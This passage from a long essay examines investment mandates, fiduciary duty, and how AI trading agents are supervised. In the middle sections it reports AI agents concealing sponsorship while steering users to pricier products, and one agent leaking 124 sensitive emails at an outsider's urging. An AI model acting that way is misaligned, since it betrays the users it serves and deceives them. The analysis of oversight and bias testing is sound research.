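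Ludwig uses investment to explain what changes when the proxy has more freedom. Suppose he gives someone a power of attorney to invest his assets as she judges best. When she buys shares, he counts as buying them, and he is intentionally handling his investments through her. But he does not intentionally buy those particular shares. It follows, he argues, that members of an organization need not know what their proxies are doing in its name. So the charity can become a shareholder in a mining company in January even if no trustee hears of it until April. An advisory client who approves a purchase, by contrast, intends that purchase.

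In this account, the investor counts as the buyer of the shares mainly because the investor authorized someone else to trade. Ludwig compares the investor with a child whose money a court-appointed guardian manages. The guardian may make the same trades, but we do not say that the child bought the shares, because the child authorized nobody.

### Can a mandate work without shared intention?

These accounts suggest an argument for using mandates with AI agents. Authorization makes the manager's trades count as the client's. The client can check holdings and trades against the written limits, and can end the arrangement, without knowing what the manager intends. If a mandate can work with a manager as detached as Baker, it might also work with an AI system whose intentions are in dispute.

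Whether an AI system can truly collaborate with a person is disputed. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025), a paper on AI in education, argues that it cannot, because it processes symbols without understanding them as a person does. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses Bratman's conditions for shared activity to identify where human and machine diverge. An AI agent adjusts to feedback and breaks the user's goal into steps, which creates a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The user believes there is a shared plan, but the agent may be doing something that does not match the user's goals. An arrangement that never depended on a shared plan would avoid that mistake.

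Ludwig's account does not extend so easily to AI, because his proxies accept their roles and exercise them intentionally. He does not require a shared intention about each trade, but the proxy still needs intentions of its own. Someone who doubts that software has any could treat the firm that runs it as the proxy. Ludwig notes that communities give functions to objects, such as banknotes and royal seals, as well as to people. In the same way, a client and an exchange could accept an order from the firm's software as the firm's order. That would settle whose order it was, but not who should be held responsible for a bad one. Even for human proxies, *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) finds that philosophers have said little about when the principal or the proxy is responsible.

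A more serious objection is that someone has to fill the gaps in the mandate, and doing that well requires understanding the client's purpose. Suppose the manager puts the endowment's cash reserve for grants in a money-market fund that can suspend withdrawals in a crisis. The statements may list it as cash, but the charity might be unable to withdraw the money when it needs it. A rule about suspensions would fix this case but not others. Furlan quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a code of rules is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Furlan also cites Wittgenstein's example of continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Any finite list of examples fits many different rules, so a person who continues it correctly understands more than the list contains.

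The best reply is that one can understand a purpose without sharing it. An interpreter can faithfully translate a speech they disagree with, and a manager who doesn't care about nurses can still predict that the trustees would reject the money-market fund. A client can test an AI system for that ability by describing unfamiliar cases and comparing its answers with the trustees' answers. Furlan argues that the problem of going beyond the examples also affects every human practice, including arithmetic, and that people manage to act rationally anyway.

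This reply answers the claim that the agent must share the client's intention, but the agent must still understand that intention. Human managers may have an advantage there, since they have usually grown up among people with aims like their clients'. An AI agent would have to demonstrate its understanding in the kind of work it will do. Even if it answered correctly in a test, it might not act on those answers later, though that is true of human managers too.

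A client could ask the agent to fill fewer gaps in the mandate and to hand the decision back whenever the mandate is unclear, but this helps only when the agent notices the problem. An agent that has classified a money-market fund as cash sees no ambiguity, so it has no reason to ask. The danger is small for an agent told to track an index, but much greater for one told to preserve a charity's purchasing power, because it can misread that goal and sincerely report that it is meeting it.

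## What binds the manager where the mandate is silent, and can it bind a machine?

Suppose the manager of the $20 million endowment sells $900,000 of an index fund that charges 0.1% a year and puts the money into a fund of unlisted companies. The new fund charges 1.5% a year, allows no withdrawals for seven years, and belongs to the manager's own firm. The trade breaks none of the mandate's written limits. The holding is 4.5% of the endowment, under the 5% cap on any one issuer. The manager has borrowed nothing, and next year's grants are still in cash. Even if the gap between the two funds' returns has a standard deviation of 20% a year, the switch by itself produces a tracking error of 0.9%, against a limit of 4%.

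Most trustees would object to it anyway. The extra fee is $12,600 a year and goes to the firm that chose the fund. If both funds earn 7% a year before fees, after seven years the charity will have about $127,000 less than if the manager had done nothing. The trustees could ban in-house funds, but the next bad trade will probably be of a kind they haven't thought of. Against such trades they rely on general legal duties, which apply whether or not the mandate mentions the trade.

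### Why the mandate has gaps

Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, argues that the gaps exist because nobody can foresee every situation, and writing an instruction for every foreseeable one costs more than it is worth. The client could take away the manager's discretion, but then the manager couldn't respond to changing conditions. Close supervision is also difficult, because the client hired the manager for skills the client lacks.

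Judging by results is unreliable too. If a real estate agent fails to sell a house, the owner can't easily tell whether the agent was lazy, the price was too high or the market was slumping. Paying by results helps, but only up to a point. An agent on a 5% commission won't put in $100 of extra effort to raise the price by $1,000, because the agent's share of the increase is only $50.

The law therefore lets the agent act first and the principal challenge the action later. It imposes a duty of loyalty, which restricts conflicts of interest, and a duty of care, which sets a standard of competence. Both are deliberately general. When a dispute reaches court, the judge decides whether the agent did what the parties would have agreed to had they anticipated the situation. In effect, as Sitkoff puts it, the court completes the contract after the fact, so the parties can draft only for events likely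 and important enough to justify the effort.

All this protects the client only if the prospect of a later challenge affects what the manager does today. Suppose a disloyal trade would earn the manager g, the chance that the client discovers and proves it is p, and the manager would then have to pay L. A purely self-interested manager stays loyal only if:

p × L > g

Many managers are more scrupulous than this, but the inequality is useful for thinking about software, which has nothing in place of scruples unless someone builds it in.

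### Missing contract terms, or a duty in its own right?

Legal scholars disagree about what fiduciary duty is. *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1993) treats it as a replacement for contract terms that were too expensive to write. A client may want the best possible return without knowing how to get it, so a detailed contract would make no sense. The manager instead promises loyalty and care, and courts fill in the terms the parties would have chosen if bargaining had cost nothing. In this account, the duty has no special moral status, and a breach is much like any other broken promise.

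Easterbrook and Fischel's main argument is that if a court gives clients more protection than they would pay for, managers will raise their fees to cover it. They compare this to a rule that every rented apartment must have three rooms. Landlords would charge more, and tenants who wanted a smaller place would be worse off. They also point out that clients can often give up the protection, for instance by hiring a lawyer who has a conflict of interest.

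Laby (2008) objects in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends* that this theory doesn't match the cases. A stockbroker's customers can't specify or monitor most of what the broker does, yet in most American states an ordinary broker is not a fiduciary. And courts have found fiduciary duties between people who had written a detailed contract. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), two men shared the profits of a hotel lease under a twenty-year agreement. Four months before the lease ended, Salmon secretly took a new one for himself. The court gave Meinhard nearly half of the new lease's value, although their agreement covered only the twenty years.

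A racehorse case is even harder for the contract theory. Two partners in Kentucky put a mare up for sale, and one of them secretly bid for her through a third person. The other bidders stopped at $60,000 and he paid $135,000, so the partnership received far more than it would have without him. The court still refused to uphold the sale. Easterbrook and Fischel could answer that the partners would have agreed in advance to ban secret bids, and perhaps they would have. But they might equally have agreed to allow such bids at a high enough price, and Laby says nobody can work out which. The contract theory isn't very informative here, because it could explain either ruling by imagining a different bargain.

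Laby proposes that the fiduciary's basic duty is to adopt the client's ends as their own. Kant called this kind of duty imperfect, meaning that it requires pursuing an end but has no fixed list of required actions, whereas a perfect duty usually forbids something specific. Because the fiduciary's duty concerns ends, courts look at motive to try to establish whose purposes the fiduciary was serving.

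Both sides accept that some of the duty is compulsory. Even Easterbrook and Fischel have written that company directors can't contract out of loyalty. Sitkoff, who favors the economic approach, thinks a compulsory core makes economic sense because it protects people who might sign the duty away without understanding the consequences, and lets outsiders know what kind of relationship they are dealing with. Smith, in *Contractually Adopted Fiduciary Duty*, goes further and calls adopting fiduciary duties by contract incoherent, since courts impose them based on the structure of a relationship.

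The two theories usually give the same answer for the endowment's manager, and under both, secretly buying the firm's own fund is a breach. They differ when the manager is a machine. If fiduciary duty is a set of terms missing from the contract, software can comply without motives, as long as somebody pays when it fails. If the duty is to adopt the client's ends, a court that looked for the software's motive might find nothing to examine. It could still look into human motives in the ordinary way, by asking why the people at the firm put their own expensive fund on the system's list of permitted investments.

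### Four duties and one trade

European law applies a duty of suitability to each trade. As it stood in January 2020, Article 54 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* required the firm to know enough about the client to judge whether "the specific transaction" fit the client's objectives and risk tolerance, whether the client could bear the financial risk, and whether the client had the experience and knowledge to understand the risks. The European Commission proposed changes to the suitability rules in 2023 as part of its Retail Investment Strategy.

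The in-house fund might pass all three. The charity intends to exist indefinitely and keeps a year's grants in cash, so it can probably afford to lock up, or even lose, 4.5% of its money. The trustees need to understand the risks of how the manager runs the portfolio, but they don't have to be experts on unlisted companies. Since the client is an organization, the firm also needs a recorded policy on whose knowledge it assesses.

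Other parts of Article 54 are harder to satisfy. The firm must consider whether an equivalent investment would suit the client, taking cost and complexity into account. When it switches a client from one investment to another, it must also be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs. The new fund would have to beat the index fund by 1.4 percentage points a year before fees to break even, and by more to compensate for the seven-year wait. A manager who has read only the firm's own brochure probably can't show that it will.

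Article 54 also provides that a firm lacking the required client information "shall not recommend" investments. It expressly applies this bar to portfolio management, even though a discretionary manager trades without recommending anything. A manager without the information would in any case have no reasonable basis for judging the trade. If nothing suitable is available, the firm must not "recommend or decide to trade". Doing nothing is then the only lawful choice, which is a useful default for any agent with a budget and a list of permitted actions.

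In America the main source is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that Congress recognized advisers as fiduciaries in the Act, as Laby notes. In a 2019 interpretation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) divided the adviser's fiduciary duty into care and loyalty. Care includes giving advice in the client's best interest and monitoring the portfolio during the relationship. Loyalty means not putting the adviser's interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Client and adviser can shape these duties by agreement, but the client can't waive them altogether.

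The trade is hardest to defend under the duty of loyalty. The trustees can't have consented to a conflict that nobody explained to them, and a vague line in the agreement about the firm's "range of products" would probably not be enough. Frankel explains in the dictionary entry *fiduciary duties* that fiduciaries must give up improper profits even if the client suffered no injury. The firm could therefore have to hand over its fees from the fund even if the investment made money for the charity.

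If an unrelated firm runs the fund instead, nobody at the manager's firm gains from the purchase, and only the duty of care is in question. The standard is objective, as Sitkoff explains, so the manager's honest enthusiasm for the fund would be no defense. A professional has to meet the standard of a prudent person with the same special skills. A court would ask whether the manager had examined the fund's holdings, compared its fees and considered the withdrawal terms.

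Trustees in most American states are also subject to some version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* describes the rule the Act replaced, which went back to a Massachusetts case of 1830. Courts assessed each investment separately, and trustees generally had to avoid risky ones. Courts now assess the portfolio as a whole. A volatile, illiquid fund that would look reckless as a trust's only investment can be a prudent 4.5% of a diversified endowment. So the trade could satisfy the American duty of prudence and still fail the European cost test, which applies to the individual switch.

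Under section 9 of the Act, a trustee who delegates must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's work. If the endowment's trustees checked the manager's record, wrote the six clauses and read every report, they would probably not be liable for the in-house fund, and the manager would have to answer for it. If they had filed the reports unread, their position would be weaker, even though the manager made the same trade.

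### Who owes the duties when software decides?

Now suppose that an AI system chose the fund and placed the order, and nobody at the firm looked at the trade first. Under Article 54(1) of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565*, the firm is still responsible for the suitability assessment, and using an automated or semi-automated system to decide on a trade does not reduce that responsibility.

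American regulators have mostly reached the same result by applying their existing rules. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they continue to apply when firms use generative AI. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. For AI agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to data, where to involve a human, how to track the agent's decisions and how to restrict its actions. Firms could follow these suggestions in very different ways.

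The subject was still fairly new to the industry. The report found that firms used generative AI mostly to summarize documents and extract information from them. A month later, Ruppert listed trade execution among the kinds of agent that firms were beginning to explore. In his post, which expressly creates no new legal requirements, he warned that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on, and that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An employee who had sat through one meeting with the trustees might know that they would hate a seven-year lock-up, although nobody had written it down.

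In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that, as Palkowski describes it, would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts in which an AI system put the firm's interests ahead of investors', for example by favoring the firm's own products. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the general duty of loyalty has to cover such cases.

It is less clear whether a trustee may delegate directly to an AI system, though Palkowski argues that this is probably lawful. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act doesn't define "agent", he found no statute that bars AI systems from the role, and courts have focused on how carefully the trustee delegated. The trustee would have to examine the system's record, data and conflicts of interest, set limits on what it may buy, and watch for changes when the supplier updates the model. The first of these tasks is difficult if the system is opaque, because it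 is hard for a trustee to prove that they were prudent in choosing a system they couldn't inspect.

But section 9 both relieves the careful trustee of responsibility for the agent's decisions and gives the agent a duty to the trust to use reasonable care. An agent who accepts the delegation also submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. Software can't accept a delegation or appear in court. If it counted as the agent, a careful trustee would escape liability and nobody else would bear it, which can't be what the drafters intended. Palkowski himself says that the trustee keeps ultimate responsibility, but that fits badly with the release from liability. A better reading is that a firm which supplies and runs the system is the agent. A trustee who runs the software alone is investing with a tool, not delegating.

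### What the agent may assume it is allowed to do

Even when it is clear who is responsible, the parties can dispute whether the agent had authority to act. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains how agency law handles incomplete instructions. An agent's actual authority comes from what the principal has indicated, and it includes implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task.

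In one example, a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier, so the agent may choose one. The principal then adds that the document must arrive by 10 a.m. and cost no more than $100 to send. If UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service charges $75, the agent may still reasonably choose UPS when the Postal Service has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

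The endowment's manager likewise has implied authority to pick funds that the mandate never names, but it is doubtful that this authority covers the firm's own fund. The purchase meets the mandate's numerical terms, but the test is what the manager could reasonably understand the trustees to want. Few managers could honestly believe that the trustees wanted to pay 15 times the fee to the manager's employer.

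Computer scientists face a version of the same problem, since nobody can list everything an AI agent should avoid. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which teaches them to fill in some of what a user leaves out. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. A person who asks for eggs presumably wants a reasonable price, but during a bird flu outbreak the reasonable price may be high. The agent then has to judge whether the user would rather go without.

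Riedl and Desai think this training leaves out loyalty. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds the same model at $425 and $450, and buys the $450 one because the company running it has a deal with the seller. The agent has been helpful, stayed within budget and done no obvious harm, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. A company can easily create this kind of conflict through the hidden instructions it gives its AI system, particularly because developers generally train models to put those instructions ahead of the user's.

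### One supervisor, 10,000 accounts

Making the firm liable provides someone to sue without ensuring that anyone at the firm exercises judgment. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article from an American law firm, calls this the "supervision paradox". One adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 AI-managed accounts with practically no ability to judge any particular decision. An adviser who spends 2,000 hours a year on supervision can give each account 12 minutes a year. If the AI makes 50 trades a year in each account, that is about 14 seconds per trade, which leaves little time to do more than approve it.

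A liable firm has good reason to build controls that don't depend on reading every trade. Riedl and Desai give two examples of companies whose controls helped them in court. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system for policing counterfeit goods, though it wasn't required to help brands this way. The system helped it win a case against Tiffany. YouTube built a system to identify possible copyright infringement, and the plaintiff in a major lawsuit limited its claims to material posted before the system existed.

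These examples support the reply, but they come from a favorable setting, because Tiffany can recognize a fake Tiffany bracelet and can afford to sue. The endowment's trustees may never learn that their manager's software is biased toward in-house funds. And if a firm can reduce its liability by showing effort, it has an incentive to build controls that would impress a judge, even if other controls would catch more mistakes.

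For ordinary errors, controls could work quite well. Software tends to repeat a mistake across many accounts, so a reviewer can look for it in a sample. If a fault affects 1% of accounts, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At 20 minutes per account, this review takes 100 hours, or 5% of the adviser's year. The adviser would be exercising real judgment about the system, though still not about most clients. The arithmetic assumes the adviser recognizes the fault on seeing it. The review also doesn't help a client whose circumstances are unlike anyone else's, for whom a human manager might have made an exception.

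Liability works less well when the fault makes money for the firm. Suppose the software puts the in-house fund into 1,000 accounts like the endowment's, earning the firm an extra $12.6 million a year in fees, and the clients have a one-in-four chance of finding out and proving their case. If the firm only has to hand back the fees, it can expect to repay $3.15 million and keep $9.45 million. By the earlier inequality, the payment on discovery would have to exceed $12.6 million ÷ 0.25, or $50.4 million, to deter a purely self-interested firm. Compensation, fines and the loss of a license can bring the total that high, but a rule that only takes back profits can't deter the firm unless the clients are certain to find out and win.

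ZwillGen also argues that training, checklists and monitoring can do a lot for the duty of care, but that loyalty is about incentives and can't be audited by looking at outcomes alone. This is true of human managers, whose motives leave few traces, but it may be less true of software. An auditor with access to the system could run the endowment's case 100 times, then repeat the runs with the ownership of the two funds swapped and everything else unchanged. If the system buys the expensive fund much more often when the firm owns it, the auditor has direct evidence of bias. Nobody can run this experiment on a person. Such testing would also raise p in the inequality, and so might achieve more than a larger penalty that firms don't expect to pay.

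Companies that develop AI systems usually owe no fiduciary duty to the end user, so ZwillGen suggests two changes to the law. The first would extend fiduciary-like duties to developers who sell systems as substitutes for professionals. American pension law provides a precedent, since it makes a company a fiduciary to the extent that it has discretion over a plan's assets, even if it has no direct relationship with the plan's members. The second would treat disloyal design as a defect under product law. ZwillGen is less keen on this because product law is better at preventing injury than betrayal. The pension model seems more promising for investment, where it is usually clear who controls the money.

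### When no regulated firm stands in between

A private user of a personal AI agent has much less to rely on. Suppose a user tells the agent to book a hall for up to $1,000, and it pays $1,400. A human agent might owe the extra $400, as in the courier example, but the software has no assets. The venue may also be able to hold the user to the booking. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an unauthorized deal if the principal gave the other side reason to think the agent had authority.

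The payment system is often the most practical protection, and using it doesn't require a lawyer. Riedl and Desai note that a bank or card company can often reverse a purchase through a chargeback if the user believes the agent acted outside its authority, and that credit limits and account checks stop some bad purchases before they happen. But the venue could reply that the user gave the agent the card. A chargeback also can't recall an email to an estranged uncle, and the user who paid $450 for the phonograph has no reason to request one.

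There is already evidence of that user's problem. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a 2026 test of 23 language models, some of them older, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. It also describes an agent that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information because someone other than its owner had called the request urgent. Better models may be harder to fool this way, but a more capable model won't necessarily be more loyal if the company that runs it instructs it to favor a sponsor.

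Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law can't simply treat the AI agent as the agent, because liability doesn't deter something with no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. It's also unclear whom to sue instead. One company may have trained the model, another may host it and a third may have built the product, while the user typically has no contract with most of them and can't see their instructions. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of employment, but courts decide that scope partly by asking about the employee's personal motives, which is little help with software. The paper suggests strict liability for some kinds of harm, and rules that shift the burden of proof to whichever company holds the evidence.

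Some limits on loyalty to the user are desirable. Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent could be dangerous if it ignored its provider's safety rules whenever the user wished. Human fiduciaries aren't supposed to break the law for their clients either. The objection to the phonograph purchase is that the provider overrode the user's interests for money and didn't disclose it. A provider could stop doing that without loosening its safety rules.

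Courts might eventually impose the missing duty. Sitkoff describes *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), in which a federal appeals court held that investment advisers are not automatically fiduciaries, but treated one as a fiduciary because he had presented himself as expert and trustworthy and the client had relied on him. A company that advertises a personal agent as acting for the user could face the same argument. Its terms of service would probably deny this duty, but Laby cites cases in which courts upheld fiduciary duties despite disclaimers. Whether the argument would succeed against an AI provider is uncertain, and few users would hire a lawyer to test it in a dispute over $400.

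## How is the manager watched, reviewed and replaced?

A client can sue over a bad trade only after finding out about it. Day to day, the endowment's trustees rely less on the courts than on people and software that check the manager's work, and on their own power to dismiss the manager. These controls determine whether the client learns of a failure in time to act on it.

### Following one trade

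Suppose the $20 million endowment owns $700,000 of shares in a carmaker and $250,000 of bonds issued by the carmaker's finance subsidiary. On January 12, the manager orders another $150,000 of the shares.

Before the order reaches the market, the firm's software compares it with a coded version of the mandate. For the 5% cap on any one issuer, the test is:

(current holding + unfilled orders + new order) ÷ portfolio value ≤ 5%

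The sum includes unfilled orders because the manager could otherwise place two orders that each pass the check but together exceed the cap. The software counts $850,000 of shares, or 4.25% of the fund, and lets the order through. It misses the bonds because whoever set up the account entered the subsidiary as a separate issuer. With the bonds included, the endowment has $1.1 million, or 5.5% of its money, in one group of companies.

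A check before the trade can prevent a breach that later checks could only discover, but it depends on how accurately the mandate's clauses are translated into code. "No borrowing" is fairly easy to translate, but a ban on companies that offend a client's religion has to become a list of names, and the software will enforce any mistakes in that list.

That night, the firm runs a second check on the whole portfolio at closing prices. Price changes can push a holding over a limit even when nobody has traded, so the firm would need this check even if the first one were perfect. In this case, the second check uses data on which companies own which, and flags the carmaker at 5.5%.

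A compliance officer now has to decide whether "any one issuer" covers both the carmaker and its subsidiary. The trustees wrote the cap so that the fund would not depend too much on one company, and if the carmaker fails, its subsidiary's bonds will probably fall too. The officer therefore records a breach, though the manager may object, correctly, that the two are separate legal entities. An officer who reported to the manager, or whose bonus depended on the portfolio's results, might well have accepted that objection.

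The custodian bank pays for the new shares and adds them to its own record of the charity's holdings. The manager can tell the custodian to buy and sell, but normally can't tell it to send the charity's money elsewhere. A dishonest manager can therefore make terrible trades but can't easily steal the $20 million. The firm also compares its records with the custodian's, and a holding that appears in only one set needs an explanation. This makes falsifying a report harder, though not impossible.

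The custodian doesn't usually judge whether the carmaker was a sensible investment. It is also less useful for assets without a market price. It can confirm that the charity owns units in a fund of unlisted companies, but it may have to rely on the firm that runs the fund to value them.

Sometimes the investment firm holds the client's assets itself or arranges for a third party to hold them. Article 49 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* requires such a firm to tell the client if a third party may hold the assets, how far the firm is responsible for that party's mistakes, and what happens if that party becomes insolvent. Under Article 63, the firm must also send the client a statement of the assets at least quarterly. If an asset has no market price, the statement must give an estimated value and say that the lack of a price probably means the asset is hard to sell.

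### Who pays for a breach?

The carmaker purchase is an active breach because the manager's own decision caused it. The usual remedy is for the firm to sell the excess promptly, pay for any loss and let the client keep any gain. If the excess shares, worth $100,000, fall 10% before the firm sells them, the firm owes the charity $10,000, and if they rise 10%, the charity keeps the $10,000 gain. A firm that could keep the gains would have a reason to break limits with its clients' money.

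The two sides can still disagree about the size of the loss. If other shares fell 4% over the same days, the firm might say that a permitted investment would have lost $4,000 anyway, so it owes $6,000 rather than the full $10,000. Either method is defensible, so the contract should specify one before anybody knows which will be cheaper.

In a passive breach, the client normally bears the gain or loss, since the manager did nothing wrong. The client can even cause the breach. A $980,000 holding is 4.9% of a $20 million fund, but if the trustees withdraw $700,000 for grants, it becomes about 5.1% of the remaining fund. The manager then has whatever period the mandate allows to bring the holding back under the cap. If its price falls during that period, the charity bears the loss. If the manager misses the deadline, keeping the excess becomes the manager's decision, and the firm should pay for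 any further loss on it.

Breaches can be corrected reliably only if someone records each one and the date it began. If no one checks whether a breach was active or passive, the firm can label an active breach passive and pass its own losses to the client.

### What the client hears, and when

Article 60 of the regulation requires portfolio managers to send each client a statement, normally every three months. It must list the holdings and their values, the fees and costs, and the income received, and compare performance with the agreed benchmark, if there is one. It must also give details of every trade, including the date, quantity and price. The trustees would therefore learn of the January 12 purchase some time after the end of March, by which time the firm should already have corrected it.

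The statement must be monthly instead of quarterly if the agreement authorizes a leveraged portfolio. A client who chooses to hear about each trade, usually by the next business day, may receive the full statement only once a year, unless the trades are in derivatives. A firm can also skip the quarterly statement if it offers a suitable online system and has evidence that the client looked at a valuation during the quarter. Looking at a valuation is a rather low standard for oversight, because a trustee could check the total and nothing else.

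Article 60 does not specifically mention breaches of the mandate. It does require a "fair and balanced" review of the manager's activities, which arguably covers a serious breach, but trustees would be wise to have the contract require the manager to list all breaches and corrections.

If the portfolio falls 10% from its value at the start of the reporting period, Article 62 requires the manager to tell the client by the end of that business day. The same applies at each further multiple of 10%. If the endowment starts a quarter at $20 million, the manager must notify it at $18 million and again at $16 million.

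ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, illustrates the rule with a €100,000 portfolio that falls to €90,000, recovers to €92,000 and then drops to €89,000. ESMA says the manager owes a notice only for the first fall, because the second crosses no new threshold in the same period. In another answer, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, ESMA says firms and clients may not agree on a higher threshold, such as 15%.

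The rule's main weakness is that it starts again every quarter. Suppose the endowment loses 9% in each of four successive quarters:

$20 million × 0.91⁴ ≈ $13.7 million

The charity has lost about 31% of its money without receiving a single notice. Attentive trustees would have seen each fall in the quarterly statements, but no notice would have alerted inattentive ones. The rule can also miss a sudden drop within a quarter. A portfolio that rises from $20 million to $23 million and then falls to $18.4 million has lost 20% from its peak, but only 8% from its opening value.

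Trustees could ask for an extra notice whenever the fund falls 10% below its highest value of the past 12 months. In the example of four 9% falls, that notice would arrive early in the second quarter, when the fund dropped below $18 million. The notice would not show whether the manager was to blame, because it would not depend on the benchmark's performance. A manager who lost 10% while the benchmark lost 15% would trigger a notice, but one who lost 5% while the benchmark gained 15% would not.

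### Fewer clients now get the notice

Lawmakers have cut back these reports since the regulation took effect. ESMA's *Post-sale reporting* (2017) confirmed that the 10% rule covered professional as well as retail clients. Article 29a of MiFID II, the EU directive on which the regulation is based, now exempts firms from sending professional clients these reports, including the quarterly statements, unless the client asks for them in writing (EUR-Lex, 2025). A charity of the endowment's size may well count as a retail client and receive the reports automatically. If its trustees agree to professional status, they should ask to keep the reports.

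A further revision of MiFID II was due to apply from about July 2029, according to the European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026). Mulder (2026) reported in *EU Friday* that the European Parliament voted down the directive containing it in November 2026.

Britain has gone further and abolished the 10% notice. From March 2020, as markets swung during the pandemic, the FCA relaxed its enforcement of the rule. In *10% depreciation notifications*, the FCA said firms need send a retail client only one notice per reporting period, provided they directed the client to general market updates and met some other conditions. The updates were meant to help clients avoid impulsive decisions. The rule ended for professional clients in July 2021, according to an earlier FCA update, and the Treasury repealed it for retail clients in January 2023. A copy of the rule applied to some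 smaller firms until the FCA removed it in October 2025. The quarterly statement remains in the FCA's rulebook.

The British change is defensible, because a notice that arrives on the worst day of a crash may prompt a frightened client to sell at the bottom, which is one of the mistakes a written policy is supposed to prevent. But without the notice, the client loses an early warning about a manager who has taken too much risk. A better notice would probably compare the loss with the benchmark's and show whether the portfolio was still within its limits.

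### Why results judge a manager slowly

Even a complete set of reports may not tell the trustees whether the manager is any good. The information ratio measures how much a manager beats the benchmark relative to the risk taken in departing from it:

IR = average yearly outperformance ÷ tracking error

If the endowment's manager beats the benchmark by 2% a year with a tracking error of 4%, the manager's information ratio is 0.5. Such a manager would be valuable, since 2% of $20 million is $400,000 a year, more than half the charity's grants.

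To see whether luck could explain the record, the trustees can calculate a t-statistic, which divides the average outperformance by its standard error. Over T years, the standard error is the tracking error divided by √T, so:

t = average outperformance ÷ (tracking error ÷ √T) = IR × √T

Researchers often treat a t-statistic of about 2 as reasonable evidence that a result isn't luck. With an information ratio of 0.5:

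2 = 0.5 × √T, so T = 16 years

Sixteen years is longer than many trustees serve. Even then, about half of managers with this much skill would still fall short of 2, because 2 is only their average result. With a ratio of 0.25, it takes 64 years to reach that average. The formula also assumes that the manager's skill stays the same and that one year's result doesn't affect the next. Over 16 years the firm will probably have replaced half the team, so the record may partly reflect the skill of people who have left.

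Checking performance every month doesn't solve the problem. It gives 12 times as many observations as checking every year, but each one contains much less outperformance relative to its noise, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the trustees dismiss any manager whose fund is behind its benchmark after three years. If yearly results follow a normal distribution, this rule will dismiss about 19% of good managers with a true information ratio of 0.5, and keep half of the managers with no skill, whose expected outperformance is zero.

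Large investors that employ many managers can also mistake luck for skill. If a pension fund employs 30 managers with no skill, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one shows a t-statistic above 2 is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. The fund may then give that manager more money.

### What happens after investors hire and fire

The evidence from pension funds looks much as this arithmetic would predict. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008), Goyal and Wahal studied how 3,400 American plan sponsors, the organizations behind pension plans and similar funds, chose and dismissed investment firms between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but those managers did not keep beating them after being hired.

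An earlier draft covered 8,204 hirings and 910 firings by 3,591 sponsors, according to a summary by Steve LeCompte, who reviews investment research. Newly hired managers of domestic shares had beaten their benchmarks by 12.0% before they were hired and by 0.7% afterwards.

Sponsors dismissed managers for many reasons, including poor performance. After being fired, the managers typically performed about as well as their benchmarks, and sometimes better. Goyal and Wahal also found that sponsors who replaced one manager with another would have earned about the same by keeping the first. Switching also costs money. If moving the endowment to a new manager costs 0.5% in trading and other expenses, the charity starts $100,000 behind.

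A follow-up, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2020), examined how sponsors delegated $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. It found that hiring was influenced by past returns and by personal connections between the investment firm and the staff of the plan or its consultant. The firms that sponsors chose went on to earn significantly less than the available firms they passed over. The version published in 2024 reports that connections affected hiring about as much as past performance did, and that connected managers did not earn higher returns afterwards.

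So professional investors seem to be poor at picking managers who will do well, even with consultants to help them. They make much the same mistake as the participants in the lottery experiment who chose the expert with the highest past earnings. Sponsors may still have good reason to dismiss a manager. All the managers in these studies knew they could lose the account, so the comparison can't show how they would have behaved if they had been safe. Clients also care about more than returns, so a sponsor who fires a manager for breaking limits or hiding a conflict of interest may have made a good decision even if the replacement earns no more.

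### Catching poor judgment

The manager can make a string of foolish but permitted investments even when the software, the compliance officer and the custodian all work perfectly. To find those investments, someone has to review what the manager chose and why, without waiting 16 years for the results.

Trustees can spot a problem in a fund's holdings long before it shows in the returns. Suppose the manager moves the endowment from 60% shares to 85%, which the tracking-error limit may allow. In a year when shares lose 20% and bonds gain 2%, the fund does 5.5 percentage points worse than its 60/40 benchmark. That gap is not very informative, since a manager with no skill and a 4% tracking error will do at least that badly about one year in 12. But the first quarterly statement after the move would have shown the 85%, and a trustee who read it could have asked why the manager had abandoned the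 60/40 mix the charity wanted.

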